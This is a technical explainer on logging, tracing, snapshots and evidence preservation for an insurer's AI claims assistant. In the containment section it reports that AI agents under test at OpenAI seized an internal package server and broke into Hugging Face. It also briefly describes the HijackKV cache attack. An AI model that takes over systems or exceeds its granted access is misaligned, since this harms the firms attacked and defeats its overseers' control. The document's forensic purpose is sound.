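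Spanner, Google's distributed database, uses physical clocks to order events. Its clock service, which relies on GPS receivers and atomic clocks in the data centres, returns an interval that should contain the true time. One event certainly precedes another if its interval ends before the other's begins. Suppose both firms in the claims assistant had such clocks, with an error of at most 1 millisecond. The cancellation would fall between .124 and .126 and the payment between .127 and .129, so the cancellation came first. If the error could be as large as 4 milliseconds, the intervals would overlap and the order would be uncertain.

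Spanner also waits before it makes a change visible. It gives the change a timestamp at the late end of the current interval, then holds the change back until that time has certainly passed. This takes about 8 milliseconds if the clock error is at most 4 milliseconds. Anyone who sees the change sees it after its timestamp, so if they then telephone a friend who makes a request, that request gets a later timestamp. This guarantee depends on the clocks staying within their stated error bounds. A clock that drifts outside its bound produces a wrong order that looks certain, so somebody has to monitor the clocks constantly.

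| Method | Cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Offset from four timestamps | Both sides log sending and receipt; fresh estimates as the clocks drift | Events lie further apart than the margin of error, or another firm offers only ordinary logs |
| Lamport clock | One number per message | Readers need a single list that never puts an effect before its cause |
| Vector clock | One number per component in every message | Fault depends on what a component could have known |
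| Hybrid logical clock | One timestamp of two parts per message; a limit on times from the future | Readers need causal order and the approximate time of day |
| Bounded-error clock | Accurate time sources, monitoring, a wait before each change | People or programs may influence one another outside the system |

For the claims assistant, the insurer could run hybrid clocks in its own gateway, harness and index, and estimate the clock offsets of the provider and the payment firm. It doesn't need to run vector clocks, because an investigator can calculate Lamport numbers and vectors from ordinary logs years later, as long as the logs link each message's receipt to its sending.

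### How a trace links the logs

Distributed tracing provides these pairs by attaching identifiers to each request. The common format is defined in *Trace Context* (2021), a recommendation from the web standards consortium W3C. It uses a header called `traceparent` with four fields, for example `00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`.

| Field | Length in hexadecimal digits | Meaning |
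|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 | Version of the format |
| Trace ID | 32 | The whole trace, here one claim |
| Parent ID | 16 | The caller's own step |
| Flags | 2 | Whether the caller may have recorded the step |

Engineers call such a step a span. When the harness sends the payment order, it includes the claim's trace ID and the number of its own span. The payment server logs both and gives its work a new span number. If the server then calls a bank, it passes on the same trace ID, with its own span number as the parent. Software can later join all the spans into a tree. A second header, `tracestate`, holds extra identifiers for firms that use different tracing products.

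Each link in the tree represents a message, so the harness sent the order before the server began the work it caused. If the harness made two calls at the same time under one parent, the tree does not show which came first. Tracing tools usually draw spans along a time axis using each component's own timestamps, so a clock error is visible when the payment appears to start 160 milliseconds before the harness ordered it. A gateway can be missing from the tree even if it lost nothing, because W3C allows a proxy to forward the header unchanged.

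Trace Context standardises the identifiers but not what a span records about a model call. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for traces and other monitoring data, is working on common names for models, token counts, tool calls and searches. It created a separate repository for these conventions on 5 May 2026 (OpenTelemetry, 2026). On 21 August, the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release from that repository, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the vendor TrueFoundry (Wang, 2026).

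The names have also changed. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 of the conventions replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.41 changed the names of tool-call spans. An investigator who searches two years of records for the newer name will miss entries that use the older one, so every record should include the version of the conventions it follows. The conventions also can't fill gaps on the provider's side. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span for a model call describes the call from the client's side. For the claims assistant, the harness makes that record, and it doesn't replace a record made by the replica.

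Tool calls often travel through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting harnesses to tool servers. The version of 28 July 2026 specifies where trace identifiers go. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` (a field for further shared data) in a message's metadata, and requires the W3C formats whenever these fields are present. Some software already used these names. In the proposal that standardised them, Model Context Protocol contributors warn that a variant such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` would break traces. In Model Context Protocol's release-candidate announcement (2026), the maintainers say they expect the standard names to let a trace run from the application through the tool server to whatever the server calls next.

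An MCP request must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, but a harness can omit the trace identifiers and still comply with the protocol. The names that clients and servers give themselves are unverified, so "payment-server" in a log doesn't prove which server answered. The new version also removes session identifiers, which investigators could previously use to group a client's requests. It deprecates MCP's own logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry as one replacement.

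Support for passing on trace IDs varies between software libraries. According to Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, the 2.x line of the Python `mcp` package passes them on by itself, but on 1.x the framework has to patch the package's internal code for servers in the same process. The Ruby library leaves the IDs untouched in incoming requests, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, would document the same convention, because users currently have to agree on the details among themselves. The insurer should therefore send a test order through every connection and check that the order's trace ID appears in the log at the other end.

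### Where traces break

Identifiers most often get lost between firms. The harness's trace then ends in a call with nothing recorded beneath it, and the payment firm's log contains a trace with no visible origin. This can happen without any fault. *MCP Tracing*, from the documentation for the tracing product Langfuse, explains that MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default, and suggests keeping them separate when different teams manage the two sides. A damaged header has a similar effect, since W3C tells the receiver to start a new trace if it cannot read the version.

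An investigator can connect the insurer's log to the payment firm's by looking for an order number that both recorded. Without one, she has to match amounts and corrected times. If the corrected times can be off by 20 milliseconds in either direction, she may be unable to distinguish two 400-euro orders that arrive 30 milliseconds apart. The insurer can avoid this by sending its own order number as an ordinary argument of the payment call and logging the reference that the payment firm returns.

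Retries cause a different error. Suppose the connection breaks after the server has paid but before the confirmation arrives. The harness must then resend the order as a new request with a new number, under the changes that Model Context Protocol (2026) lists for the July version. Under the July draft of the Model Context Protocol transport rules, the server must treat the broken connection as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but by then it has already paid. The trace shows two calls with the same arguments, the first without a result. Adding up the orders gives 800 euros, whether the server paid once or twice.

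A repeated call does not always indicate a failure. If a tool needs confirmation from the user, it returns a request for more input, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One approved payment then normally produces two calls. The result of the first has the type `input_required`, so an analyst can exclude that call from the count. MCP's request numbers don't help identify repeats because they need to be unique only among a sender's unanswered requests, and the same number may recur many times a day. The harness should give each payment its own number and keep it the same on every attempt. The server can then reject a second payment with the same number, and an analyst can count payments instead of calls.

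One request can affect another through shared storage without any trace linking the two. For example, while handling one claim, an employee corrects a clause in the document index. Two minutes later, the assistant retrieves the new wording for another customer and pays 400 euros instead of 300. Each claim has its own trace, and neither contains a reference to the other. The only symptom may be that two similar claims, with the same instructions and model version, led to different payments.

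If the index logs the version number and the trace ID with every change, the version number in the second claim's search result can be used to find the employee's correction. OpenTelemetry also lets a span link to a span in another trace, but only a program that has information about the connection can add the link. MCP's switch to stateless requests may help, because a tool server that needs to keep state between calls now issues an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. If the harness logs the arguments, a search for the identifier will find every call that used it, across all traces.

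### Sampling

Recording every span is expensive, so many firms keep only a sample. If three components each keep 10 per cent of traces and choose independently, the chance that all three keep a given trace is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If they share a single decision about whether to keep each trace, they keep 1 in 10 traces complete, using the same amount of storage.

| 10,000 claims a day | Independent choices | Shared decision |
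|---|---|---|
| Complete traces | 10 | 1,000 |
| Traces with two of the three parts | 270 | 0 |
| Traces with one part | 2,430 | 0 |
| Traces with no part | 7,290 | 9,000 |

The fragments in the first column are also misleading, because a harness trace without a payment span looks the same whether the payment firm dropped the identifiers, chose not to keep the span or never received the order. Each component should log its sampling rule and rate so an investigator knows how many gaps to expect.

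Components can share the decision by passing it along with the request. The last bit of `traceparent` indicates whether the caller may have recorded the trace, and W3C advises the receiver to respect it. The receiver may still ignore the bit, because the caller may be faulty, the receiver may be too busy, or an outsider may set the bit on every request to overload the receiver's storage.

Components can also separately make the same decision about whether to keep a trace by calculating it from the trace ID. If they all keep the traces whose IDs fall in the lowest tenth of the range, they keep the same ones. If their rates differ, say 5, 10 and 20 per cent, they still keep 5 per cent of traces in full, compared with 0.1 per cent if they choose independently. This works only if the IDs are random. An OpenTelemetry update on sampling explains that the next version of the W3C format adds a flag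 indicating that 56 bits of the ID are random. That version was still a draft at the time of the update. In April 2026, W3C (2026) closed an issue about the even distribution of the random part and marked the correction for inclusion in that version.

Even when the firms share a sampling decision, nine out of ten claims have no trace. The remaining traces are enough for an engineer looking for slow components, but not for an auditor asking about one particular payment. A firm can instead wait for the outcome and keep every trace that contains an error or a payment above 300 euros. The other firms then have to hold their own spans until they learn of the decision, and a payment firm may have no reason to do that for an insurer. The insurer should keep every record of payments, approvals and refusals, and sample only the more detailed technical data.

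## Taking a snapshot of a running deployment

A trace follows one claim, so it can't show how much of the assistant's budget was left at a given moment. The remaining budget depends on all the open claims, including any payment order that has left the harness but not yet reached the payment server. To work it out, the insurer needs a snapshot that follows a consistent cut and includes the messages in transit. Methods for taking a snapshot range from stopping the whole deployment to reading its logs afterwards.

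### Pausing everything

In the simplest method, a coordinating program signals every component to stop, waits for all of them to confirm, has each save its state and then lets them continue. The components stop at slightly different moments, but none sends anything until the pause ends, so the record can't show a message as received without also showing it as sent. The record must also include any messages still on the network, unless the gateway first holds back new claims until the open ones have finished and the connections are empty.

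*Lightweight Asynchronous Snapshots for Distributed Dataflows* (Carbone, Fóra and colleagues, 2015) reports the effect of such pauses on Apache Flink, a program that processes continuous streams of data. On ten machines, each pause lasted one or two seconds. The pauses slowed the work considerably when snapshots were frequent and much less when snapshots were rare. A pause once a night would hardly inconvenience the insurer's customers, although letting the open claims finish first could take half a minute or more. The bigger obstacle is the payment firm, which has other customers and is unlikely to stop for an insurer's snapshot.

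### The marker algorithm

Chandy and Lamport's algorithm takes a snapshot without stopping anything. It treats each connection as two channels, one in each direction, and sends a marker along every channel. A marker is a special message that has no effect on the components' ordinary work. Any component can start the snapshot by recording its own state, and all components then follow three rules:

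1. After recording its state, a component sends a marker on each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there.
2. If a marker reaches a component that has not yet recorded its state, the component records it at once. It also records the channel that delivered the marker as empty.
3. On every other incoming channel, the component lists the messages that arrive after it has recorded its own state and before that channel's marker. This list is the recorded state of the channel.

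The snapshot is complete once every component has received a marker on all its incoming channels, as Kshemkalyani and Singhal (2008) explain in *Global State and Snapshot Recording Algorithms*. The components then send their recordings to a program that assembles them.

Suppose the claims assistant may spend 1,000 euros a day. The harness subtracts the amount of each payment order from this budget when it sends the order, and the payment server keeps a running total of the orders it has received, starting from 0. The remaining budget, the orders in transit and the server's total should always add up to 1,000 euros.

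| Step | Event | Harness | Server | Entry in the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness sends an order for 400 euros | 600 | 0 | |
| 2 | Server starts the snapshot and sends a marker | 600 | 0 | Server: 0 |
| 3 | Order reaches the server | 600 | 400 | In transit to the server: 400 |
| 4 | Server's marker reaches the harness, which sends its own marker | 600 | 400 | Harness: 600; nothing in transit to the harness |
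| 5 | Harness's marker reaches the server | 600 | 400 | Server closes the list for this channel |

The snapshot contains 600 euros at the harness, 400 in transit and 0 at the server, which makes 1,000. Someone who added only the two recorded balances would get 600 and might look for a missing 400 euros.

The algorithm includes the order in the snapshot because the channel delivers messages in the sequence they were sent. The harness's marker therefore arrives after everything the harness sent before recording its state and before everything it sent later. If the server confirms the payment right after step 3, the confirmation reaches the harness after the server's marker, so the snapshot correctly leaves it out.

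A snapshot adds little traffic. If the harness connects to the gateway, the index, both replicas and the payment server, and each replica connects to the cache, there are seven connections. A snapshot then takes fourteen markers, one in each direction on each connection.

### When an assumption fails

Chandy and Lamport assume that channels lose no messages and deliver them in order within a finite time, and that every component follows the rules. The next table shows what can happen to the 1,000 euros when one of these assumptions fails.

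| Failure | Total in the snapshot |
|---|---|
| The network loses the order | 600 euros. The harness has deducted an order that will never arrive, so the shortfall is real |
| The network loses a marker | None. The receiver never closes the channel, so the snapshot never finishes |
| A component crashes before sending its markers | None, for the same reason |
| The harness's marker overtakes the order | 600 euros. The server closes the channel before the order arrives |
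| An order overtakes the marker sent before it | 1,400 euros. The harness recorded 1,000 before sending the order, and the server counted the order before recording its total |
| A program between harness and server passes on orders but no markers | Possibly 1,400 euros, because nothing makes the server record its total before the order arrives |

An unfinished snapshot does little harm, since the coordinator can set a deadline, discard the attempt if it passes and start again. Reordering is more dangerous because the snapshot still finishes and looks complete. TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, keeps data in order within one connection but not across several, and a harness may well use several connections to the same server. The program in the last row could be a message queue that nobody thought of as a component, so the insurer should list every program that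 handles an order before it relies on markers. A firm that refuses to take part leaves a similar gap, and retrying the snapshot will not fill it.

### Colours instead of markers

*On Distributed Snapshots* (Lai and Yang, 1987) removed the need for ordered channels by labelling ordinary messages. Every component starts white and turns red when it records its state. It labels each message it sends with its current colour. A white component must record its state before it accepts a red message.

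This corrects the total from 1,400 euros to 1,000 euros. The harness has recorded 1,000 euros and turned red, so its order is red. The server is still white when the order arrives, so it records 0 before accepting the order.

To find the messages in transit, each component keeps a list of every message it has sent and received. A message was in transit if it is on the sender's list but not on the receiver's. These lists can become long, but components can clear them after each snapshot if the previous snapshot remains available. Every component must also eventually record its state even if nothing prompts it, because a component that receives no red messages would otherwise stay white.

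*Efficient Algorithms for Distributed Snapshots and Global Virtual Time Approximation* (Mattern) replaces the lists with counters. The messages in transit are exactly the white messages that reach red components, so a red component sends the coordinator a copy of each one it receives. Each component also records, as part of its state, the number of messages it has sent minus the number it has received. The sum of these numbers over all components is how many copies the coordinator should expect. If the harness has sent one order and the server has received nothing, the sum is 1, and the coordinator waits for one copy. For repeated snapshots, Mattern uses three colours in rotation.

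Colours probably suit the claims assistant better than markers. Many tool servers only answer requests and cannot initiate a marker message, whereas a colour can travel in a request or reply that would be sent anyway. For calls through the Model Context Protocol, the harness could put the colour in the `baggage` field. The payment server would still have to act on the colour and return its own in the reply.

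Mattern cites a proof by Taylor that, if channels can reorder messages, a method that attaches no such information to them has to delay them. In a method by Hélary, for example, a component that has recorded its state sends nothing to a neighbour until a message confirms that the neighbour has recorded its state too.

### Barriers in stream processors

The stream processor Flink uses a variant of the marker algorithm that avoids recording messages in transit. A stream processor passes records through a series of tasks. To update its document index, the insurer might use one task to read revised policies, another to split them into passages and a third to add the passages to the index.

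In Carbone and colleagues' method, a coordinator regularly inserts a barrier into every input stream. When a barrier arrives on one of a task's inputs, the task stops reading that input until barriers have arrived on all the others. It then saves its state, sends the barrier on and resumes reading. When it saves its state, the task has processed everything ahead of the barriers and nothing behind them, so the snapshot doesn't have to include messages in transit.

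The drawback is that some inputs have to wait. In tests with a billion records, Carbone and colleagues took a snapshot every three seconds on clusters of up to 40 machines, and performance still grew in proportion to the number of machines. They tested one artificial workload and gave only sketches of their proofs.

The first task saves its position in the input, so a snapshot of the index corresponds to an exact point in the sequence of policy revisions. If the assistant cited an outdated clause, an investigator could use that position to check whether the revision had reached the index by then.

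The basic method fails if the tasks form a loop, because each task would wait for a barrier that can't arrive until the task itself has sent one on. The claims assistant contains such a loop, since the harness sends prompts to a replica and acts on the replies. In Carbone and colleagues' version for loops, the task where the loop closes saves its state and sends the barrier on without waiting for a barrier from the loop. It then logs everything that arrives from the loop until the barrier returns. For this to work, the provider's replicas would have to pass barriers back, so the insurer is more likely to use the method for its index than for the whole assistant.

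Flink's snapshots exist mainly for recovery. After a failure, the system returns to the latest completed one, as *Failure Transparency in Stateful Dataflow Systems (Technical Report)* (2024) explains. Operators have little reason to keep older ones, so an insurer that wants them as evidence must arrange separately for them to be kept. According to *Fault Tolerance for Stream Processing Engines* (2016), Flink also offers savepoints, which operators trigger by hand, usually before upgrading or moving an application. An investigator could use one to preserve the pipeline's state after an incident.

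### Positions in logs

An investigator can also construct a snapshot months later if each component keeps an append-only log, whose existing entries can't be changed. She chooses a position in each log, then rebuilds the component's state by starting from a known state and applying every entry up to that position. She finds the messages in transit by Lai and Yang's subtraction, taking the messages logged as sent and removing those logged as received.

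The positions must form a consistent cut. She can start with the last entry before noon in each log, by that log's own clock, and look for a message that is recorded as received up to these positions but not as sent. If she finds one, she moves the receiver's position back to just before the message arrived. This may exclude a message that the receiver sent later, so she repeats the check until every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent.

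In the collector's first reading, the server had paid an order that the harness had not yet sent. She makes the reading consistent by moving the server's position back to the beginning of its log. The procedure removes only entries that depend on something outside her starting selection, so she loses few entries if the clocks are roughly right.

The logs must contain every change of state. The harness's budget is easy to rebuild from a list of orders with amounts, but nobody can rebuild the prefix cache from a replica log that contains only request numbers and durations. Replaying a long log takes time, so a component should regularly save its state and its position in the log. The investigator can then start from the last saved state.

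The following table lists the methods from the most to the least disruptive.

| Method | Effect on the deployment | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Everything stops | One firm controls every component and needs a state that really existed |
| Barriers | Some inputs wait | Data flows mostly in one direction, as into a document index |
| Markers | One extra message per channel | Channels keep messages in order, and components can send at any time |
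| Colours | A label on every message | Messages may overtake one another, or components only answer requests |
| Log positions | None beyond the logging | The question arises later, and the logs contain every change of state |

### What a snapshot can settle

A snapshot may show a state that the system was never in, unless the whole system was paused. Suppose the harness has 1,000 euros, and the server has 100 euros from a payment that a bank returned. The harness starts a snapshot, records 1,000 euros and sends its marker. It then sends an order for 400 euros, which leaves it with 600.

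Before the marker arrives, the server sends the 100 euros back to the harness. When the marker arrives, the server records 0 euros and sends its own marker. The refund reaches the harness before that marker, so the harness records 100 euros in transit. The snapshot shows 1,000 euros at the harness, 100 in transit and 0 at the server. The total is right, but the harness had only 600 euros by the time the refund was in transit.

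The recorded state was still possible, because the order and the refund were concurrent and the refund could have left first without changing anything else. Chandy and Lamport prove this in general by dividing the events into those before and those after each component's recording. Wherever an "after" event immediately precedes a "before" event from another component, they swap the two. The swap is always possible because a message sent after the sender's recording travels behind a marker, so it cannot arrive before the receiver's own recording. Repeated swaps put all the "before" events first, and those events lead to exactly the state in the snapshot. The system could therefore have gone from its state at the start of the snapshot to the recorded state, and from there to its actual state at the end.

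This is enough to establish stable properties, which stay true once they become true, such as "the server has paid the carpet claim". Suppose a snapshot starts at 12:00:00 and ends at 12:00:02. If it shows the payment, the server had paid by 12:00:02. If it doesn't, the server had not paid by 12:00:00, but may have paid in the next two seconds. Mattern points out that even an old snapshot gives a lower limit for numbers that can only rise. If it shows 180 payments, the server has made at least 180 by now.

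A snapshot can also show that a rule about totals was broken. All the events in it happened, so if the money does not add up and the method's assumptions held, at least one event created or lost money.

Deadlock is unusual because uncoordinated recordings can be enough to detect it. Lai and Yang prove that a group of components is deadlocked if all of them are idle, each is waiting only for others in the group, and the number of messages received equals the number sent on every channel between them. These counts would have ruled out the ghost deadlock that Babaoğlu and Marzullo describe, because server 3 had received one more request from server 1 than server 1 had sent when server 1 replied.

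A snapshot can't show whether two temporary conditions occurred at the same time. Even if it shows both replicas overloaded, the overloads may have happened several seconds apart. To find out, an investigator needs timestamps with known error limits.

### What to save first after an incident

Suppose the claims assistant has been overpaying claims all morning and is still doing so. The insurer wants to stop the payments without erasing the evidence of what caused them. A reasonable order is:

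1. Block the payment tool and leave everything else running.
2. Switch off automatic restarts, removal of idle machines and deletion of old logs.
3. Take the suspect replica out of rotation.
4. Copy memory, then temporary files, then disks, and note each component's position in its log.
5. Collect logs from monitoring services and other firms.
6. Revoke credentials, restart components and install corrected software.

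If an intruder is still active, revoking credentials may have to come first. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, recommend starting with the data that disappears soonest. Forensics Wiki's *Digital evidence* lists an order for a typical computer, from processor registers and memory through temporary files and disks to remote logs and archives. For the claims assistant, this might become:

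| Evidence | What destroys it |
|---|---|
| Requests in progress and the prefix cache, in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model | New requests, or a restart |
| Conversations and unanswered tool calls in the harness's memory | The end of the program |
| Temporary files | Removal of the container or a restart |
| Logs and index files on disk | Automatic deletion, or an update to the index |
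| Copies in a monitoring service | The end of the storage period |

Brezinski and Killalea advise working through each machine step by step, but dividing the machines among a team when there are several. This saves time, but components are then copied at different moments, so the copies may not form a consistent cut. If each person notes the last log entry when copying, an investigator can bring an older copy up to date by applying the later entries.

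Engineers often restart a replica that misbehaves, but this clears its GPU memory. The provider can instead leave the replica running and send all new requests to another one. If the provider lets the replica finish its open requests, customers get their answers, but the state of those requests is lost and their intermediate results may replace older cache entries. If the open requests are the main evidence, the provider has to freeze the replica immediately and let them fail, though not everything in the cache justifies failing customers' requests.

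### Copying machines and GPU memory

Software that runs virtual machines can usually save a machine's memory and disk together, but it often can't save the memory of a GPU assigned to the machine. A container, an isolated group of programs that shares the host's operating system, needs a different method. Its files consist of a read-only image and a layer of changes. The investigator needs to capture the programs' memory and the layer of changes at the same moment, and record the version of the image.

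A common tool for copying the memory of running programs on Linux is CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace). In the tests that *CRIU* (2024) describes, it failed on programs that used a GPU and when it ran inside a container. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025), in *CRIUgpu*, then presented an extension for Nvidia and AMD GPUs, which has been part of CRIU since version 4.0. On Nvidia hardware, it makes a copy in four steps:

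1. It blocks new GPU operations and waits for running ones to finish. If they take more than 10 seconds, it gives up and tries to return the program to normal.
2. It freezes the parts of the program that run on the ordinary processor.
3. It moves the contents of the GPU's memory into the computer's main memory and releases the GPU.
4. It saves everything to storage as one copy.

The second step matters because some programs monitor their own GPU tasks. Stoyanov and colleagues mention Ollama, a program for running language models, which restarts GPU tasks that stop responding. If an investigator froze only the GPU, Ollama might restart the task she was trying to copy.

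Saving a training run of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model took 77 seconds on a server with an H100 GPU, and restoring it took 39 seconds. Writing to a hard disk took 47 of the 77 seconds, so faster storage would probably shorten the save. On a server with an older A100, saving took 146 seconds and restoring took 99. The program used 54 gigabytes of GPU memory in both cases. A replica that serves customers may take a different amount of time, but it cannot answer requests during the copy.

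Older tools intercept and log every command sent to the GPU, then replay the commands later to recreate its state. They have to be in place before the incident, and they slow the program down. Some GPU operations also give slightly different results each time, so the recreated state may differ from the original. A direct copy of the state avoids this problem, so it is better evidence.

A copy made with Nvidia's tool can only be restored on the same type and number of GPUs, so a copy from a machine with four A100s can't be restored on one with eight. The provider therefore needs matching hardware for as long as it may want to restore the copy. When Stoyanov and colleagues published their paper in February 2025, the tool also did not support NCCL, a library that programs use to coordinate GPUs, but they expected a later driver to add support. A provider that spreads its model over several machines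 should test the tool's current version before an incident.

### How containment destroys evidence

Containment means stopping an incident from doing more damage. Shutting down a server is often the quickest way, but it erases its memory. Revoking credentials may also lock investigators out of logs that another firm holds.

Waiting can also damage evidence. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Before that, agents had taken control of Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced suspicious network activity to the test on 27 June, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

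The agents' activity continued until Artifactory failed on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Preserving the storage kept the files and settings, but a server loses what is in its memory when it shuts down, unless someone copies it first. The agents had also been able to run commands with Artifactory's permissions for about a week, so they could have altered any log that Artifactory could write to.

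Hugging Face's investigators collected evidence while they were still stopping the intrusion. The agents had been working from a compromised machine outside the company. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and used them to reconstruct the attack. Those logs might have been lost if someone had shut down or wiped the machine first.

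## Recording caches and model replicas, and replaying a run

A provider can freeze a replica and copy its GPU memory after a serious incident, but it can't realistically do this for every disputed claim. For the carpet claim, an investigator has to rely on what the provider logged at the time about the model that answered and the stored data it used. If the log is detailed enough, she can also rerun the request and compare the new reply with the logged one.

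### Identifying the model that answered

The harness requests a model by name, say `claims-model-2`, and the provider's reply carries the same name. As *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out, that name is only the provider's claim about which model it ran. Even if the claim is true, the name is too vague, because the provider can change several things that affect the reply without changing the name.

| Item | What it is | What to record for each replica |
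|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Hash of every weight file |
| Tokenizer | The rules that split text into tokens | Hash of the vocabulary and rules, and of the template that formats a conversation |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights, often trained for one customer | Hash, and the requests that used it |
| Quantisation | Storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory | Format for the weights and for the prefix cache |
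| Serving code | The software that loads the model, groups requests and picks tokens | Hash of the installed software, start-up settings |
| Hardware | The GPUs that run the replica | Type, number and driver version |

A replica can hash its files once, when it starts, and put all the items into one list. The hash of that list serves as the replica's identity. The replica adds this hash and its instance number to the log entry for each request, and the provider keeps the full list. If the provider also returns the identity hash with each reply, the harness can log it too.

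Hashing the weight files alone would miss important changes. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) switched one model to 4-bit numbers with a start-up option in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Such an option makes the model compute less precisely but leaves the files on disk unchanged. *DiFR* also describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that for weeks kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts. At some firms that host the Kimi K2 model, tool calls were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to those of a reference version. A payment is a tool call, so the insurer has good reason to want the serving code in the record.

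An adapter's record can extend back to its training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports repeating 2,100 steps of fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data) with bit-for-bit identical results. An auditor could use such a record to check that the adapter came from the data the insurer approved.

The provider still reports all these hashes itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a hardware feature, the trusted execution environment, that produces hard-to-fake evidence of how a computer is configured.

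### Two versions under one name

Providers often use rolling updates, installing a new version on one replica at a time so that the others can keep answering. Suppose the provider updates the claims assistant's model this way on the day of the carpet claim.

| Time | Replica A | Replica B |
|---|---|---|
| Until 11:40 | Old version | Old version |
| 11:40 to 11:45 | Restarting | Old version |
| 11:45 to 12:10 | New version | Old version |
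| 12:10 to 12:15 | New version | Restarting |
| From 12:15 | New version | New version |

The model's reply about the carpet arrived at 11:59:59, when both versions were live under the name `claims-model-2`. Neither a log with only that name nor a release note with the date of the update would show which version replied. The provider's timetable would narrow it down only if the log also identified the replica.

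A single claim can involve both versions. If a claim needs five model calls and the provider randomly assigns each call to a replica, the chance that the same version answers all five is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6 per cent. Each call's entry should include the identity hash, because a single hash for the whole claim could be correct for the first call and wrong for later ones.

The update also affects the prefix cache, because cached keys and values depend on the weights that produced them. Replica A must not reuse entries that replica B computed with the old weights. The provider should store the identity hash with every cache entry and let a replica read only entries whose hash matches its own. Otherwise, the new version might use the old version's intermediate results, and the identity hash in the request log would correctly identify the new version but omit the old one.

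### What to keep from each cache

The claims assistant might use four kinds of stored data, and they need different treatment.

| Stored data | What to do | What to log with each request |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix cache | Recompute it from the tokens | Number of tokens taken from the cache, identity hash of the replica that computed them |
| Cache of whole responses | Copy the reply and keep a reference to the request that first produced it | Whether the reply came from the cache, its age, the original identity hash |
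| Search index | Keep a reference to the version, and copy the passages returned | Index version, ranking, version of the model that encodes the passages |
| Agent memory | Copy every version of every note | Notes the assistant read or wrote |

The prefix cache is too large to copy routinely. Suppose the provider's model has 80 layers, each with 8 heads that store keys and values of 128 numbers, at two bytes a number. For every token, the cache holds one key and one value per head and layer:

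2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes.

A conversation of 131,072 tokens takes up 40 GiB in the cache, but only half a megabyte as a list of token numbers at four bytes each. The claims assistant's standing instructions are 50 kilobytes of text, which might come to 12,500 tokens and take up about 4 gigabytes in the cache.

Copying the cache is also usually unnecessary, because the tokens and the model determine what it should contain. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a serving engine built around this rule. The engine uses hashes to find stored text that might match a new prompt, then compares the tokens before reusing anything, so it can't confuse two texts that share a hash.

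Recomputing the cache shows the investigator what it should have contained, which may differ from what it did contain. Qin and colleagues cite HijackKV, an attack on caches that reuse stored text regardless of its position in the prompt. The attacker's text can influence another customer's request through the cached values, and a recomputed cache would show no trace of the attack. If the investigator suspects the cache itself, the provider has to copy the entries before new requests replace them.

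A customer can sometimes detect a prefix cache from outside, because the model processes cached prompts faster. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied statistical tests to response times and found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared a cache across users, though they may have changed their practices since early 2025. The researchers were worried about privacy, since a fast response could reveal that someone else had recently sent the same prompt. Their result also matters for a record, because it means that a stranger's request can affect how the provider handles the insurer's. The harness should log the time to the first token of each reply. A fast reply suggests that the cache supplied part of the prompt, but doesn't show what the entry contained.

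A cache of whole responses stores finished replies and returns them when the same question is asked again. Suppose a policyholder asks whether her policy covers burst pipes, and the gateway returns a reply that the model wrote on Monday. If the insurer revised the policy on Tuesday, the reply is outdated even though the index and the model are both current. No replica processed her question, so a log entry with today's model version would be false. The gateway should copy the reply into the log with the identity hash from Monday. Some caches also return a stored reply when a new question is similar to an old one, so the log should include both questions.

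A version number for the document index is enough only if the insurer can still rebuild that version. Many indexes use a separate model to convert passages into lists of numbers, then search for the closest match. A change to that model can alter the ranking even if no policy has changed. Fast search methods are also often approximate, so a rebuilt index may return different passages for the same query. The passages the assistant received are short, so the insurer can avoid these problems by copying them into the record.

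Agent memory consists of notes an assistant writes for its own later use, such as "customer sent photographs of the carpet on 3 May". Nobody can reliably recompute these notes, because the model wrote them during earlier conversations and may since have overwritten them. The harness should save each new version as a separate entry, with the number of the claim that led to it. An investigator who finds a false note can then look up the conversation it came from and every later claim that used it.

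### Why the same prompt can give a different reply

To replay the carpet claim, the investigator sends the model the logged prompt and compares the new reply with the logged one. When the model calls a tool, she supplies the logged result, because a real call to the payment server would pay the 400 euros again. She uses the logged prompt for each model call, so that a different first reply doesn't change the later prompts.

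Models usually choose tokens partly by chance. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, and at a temperature of zero the model always takes the token with the highest score. In practice, the same prompt often gives different replies even with the same seed or a temperature of zero, though either should make the replies identical.

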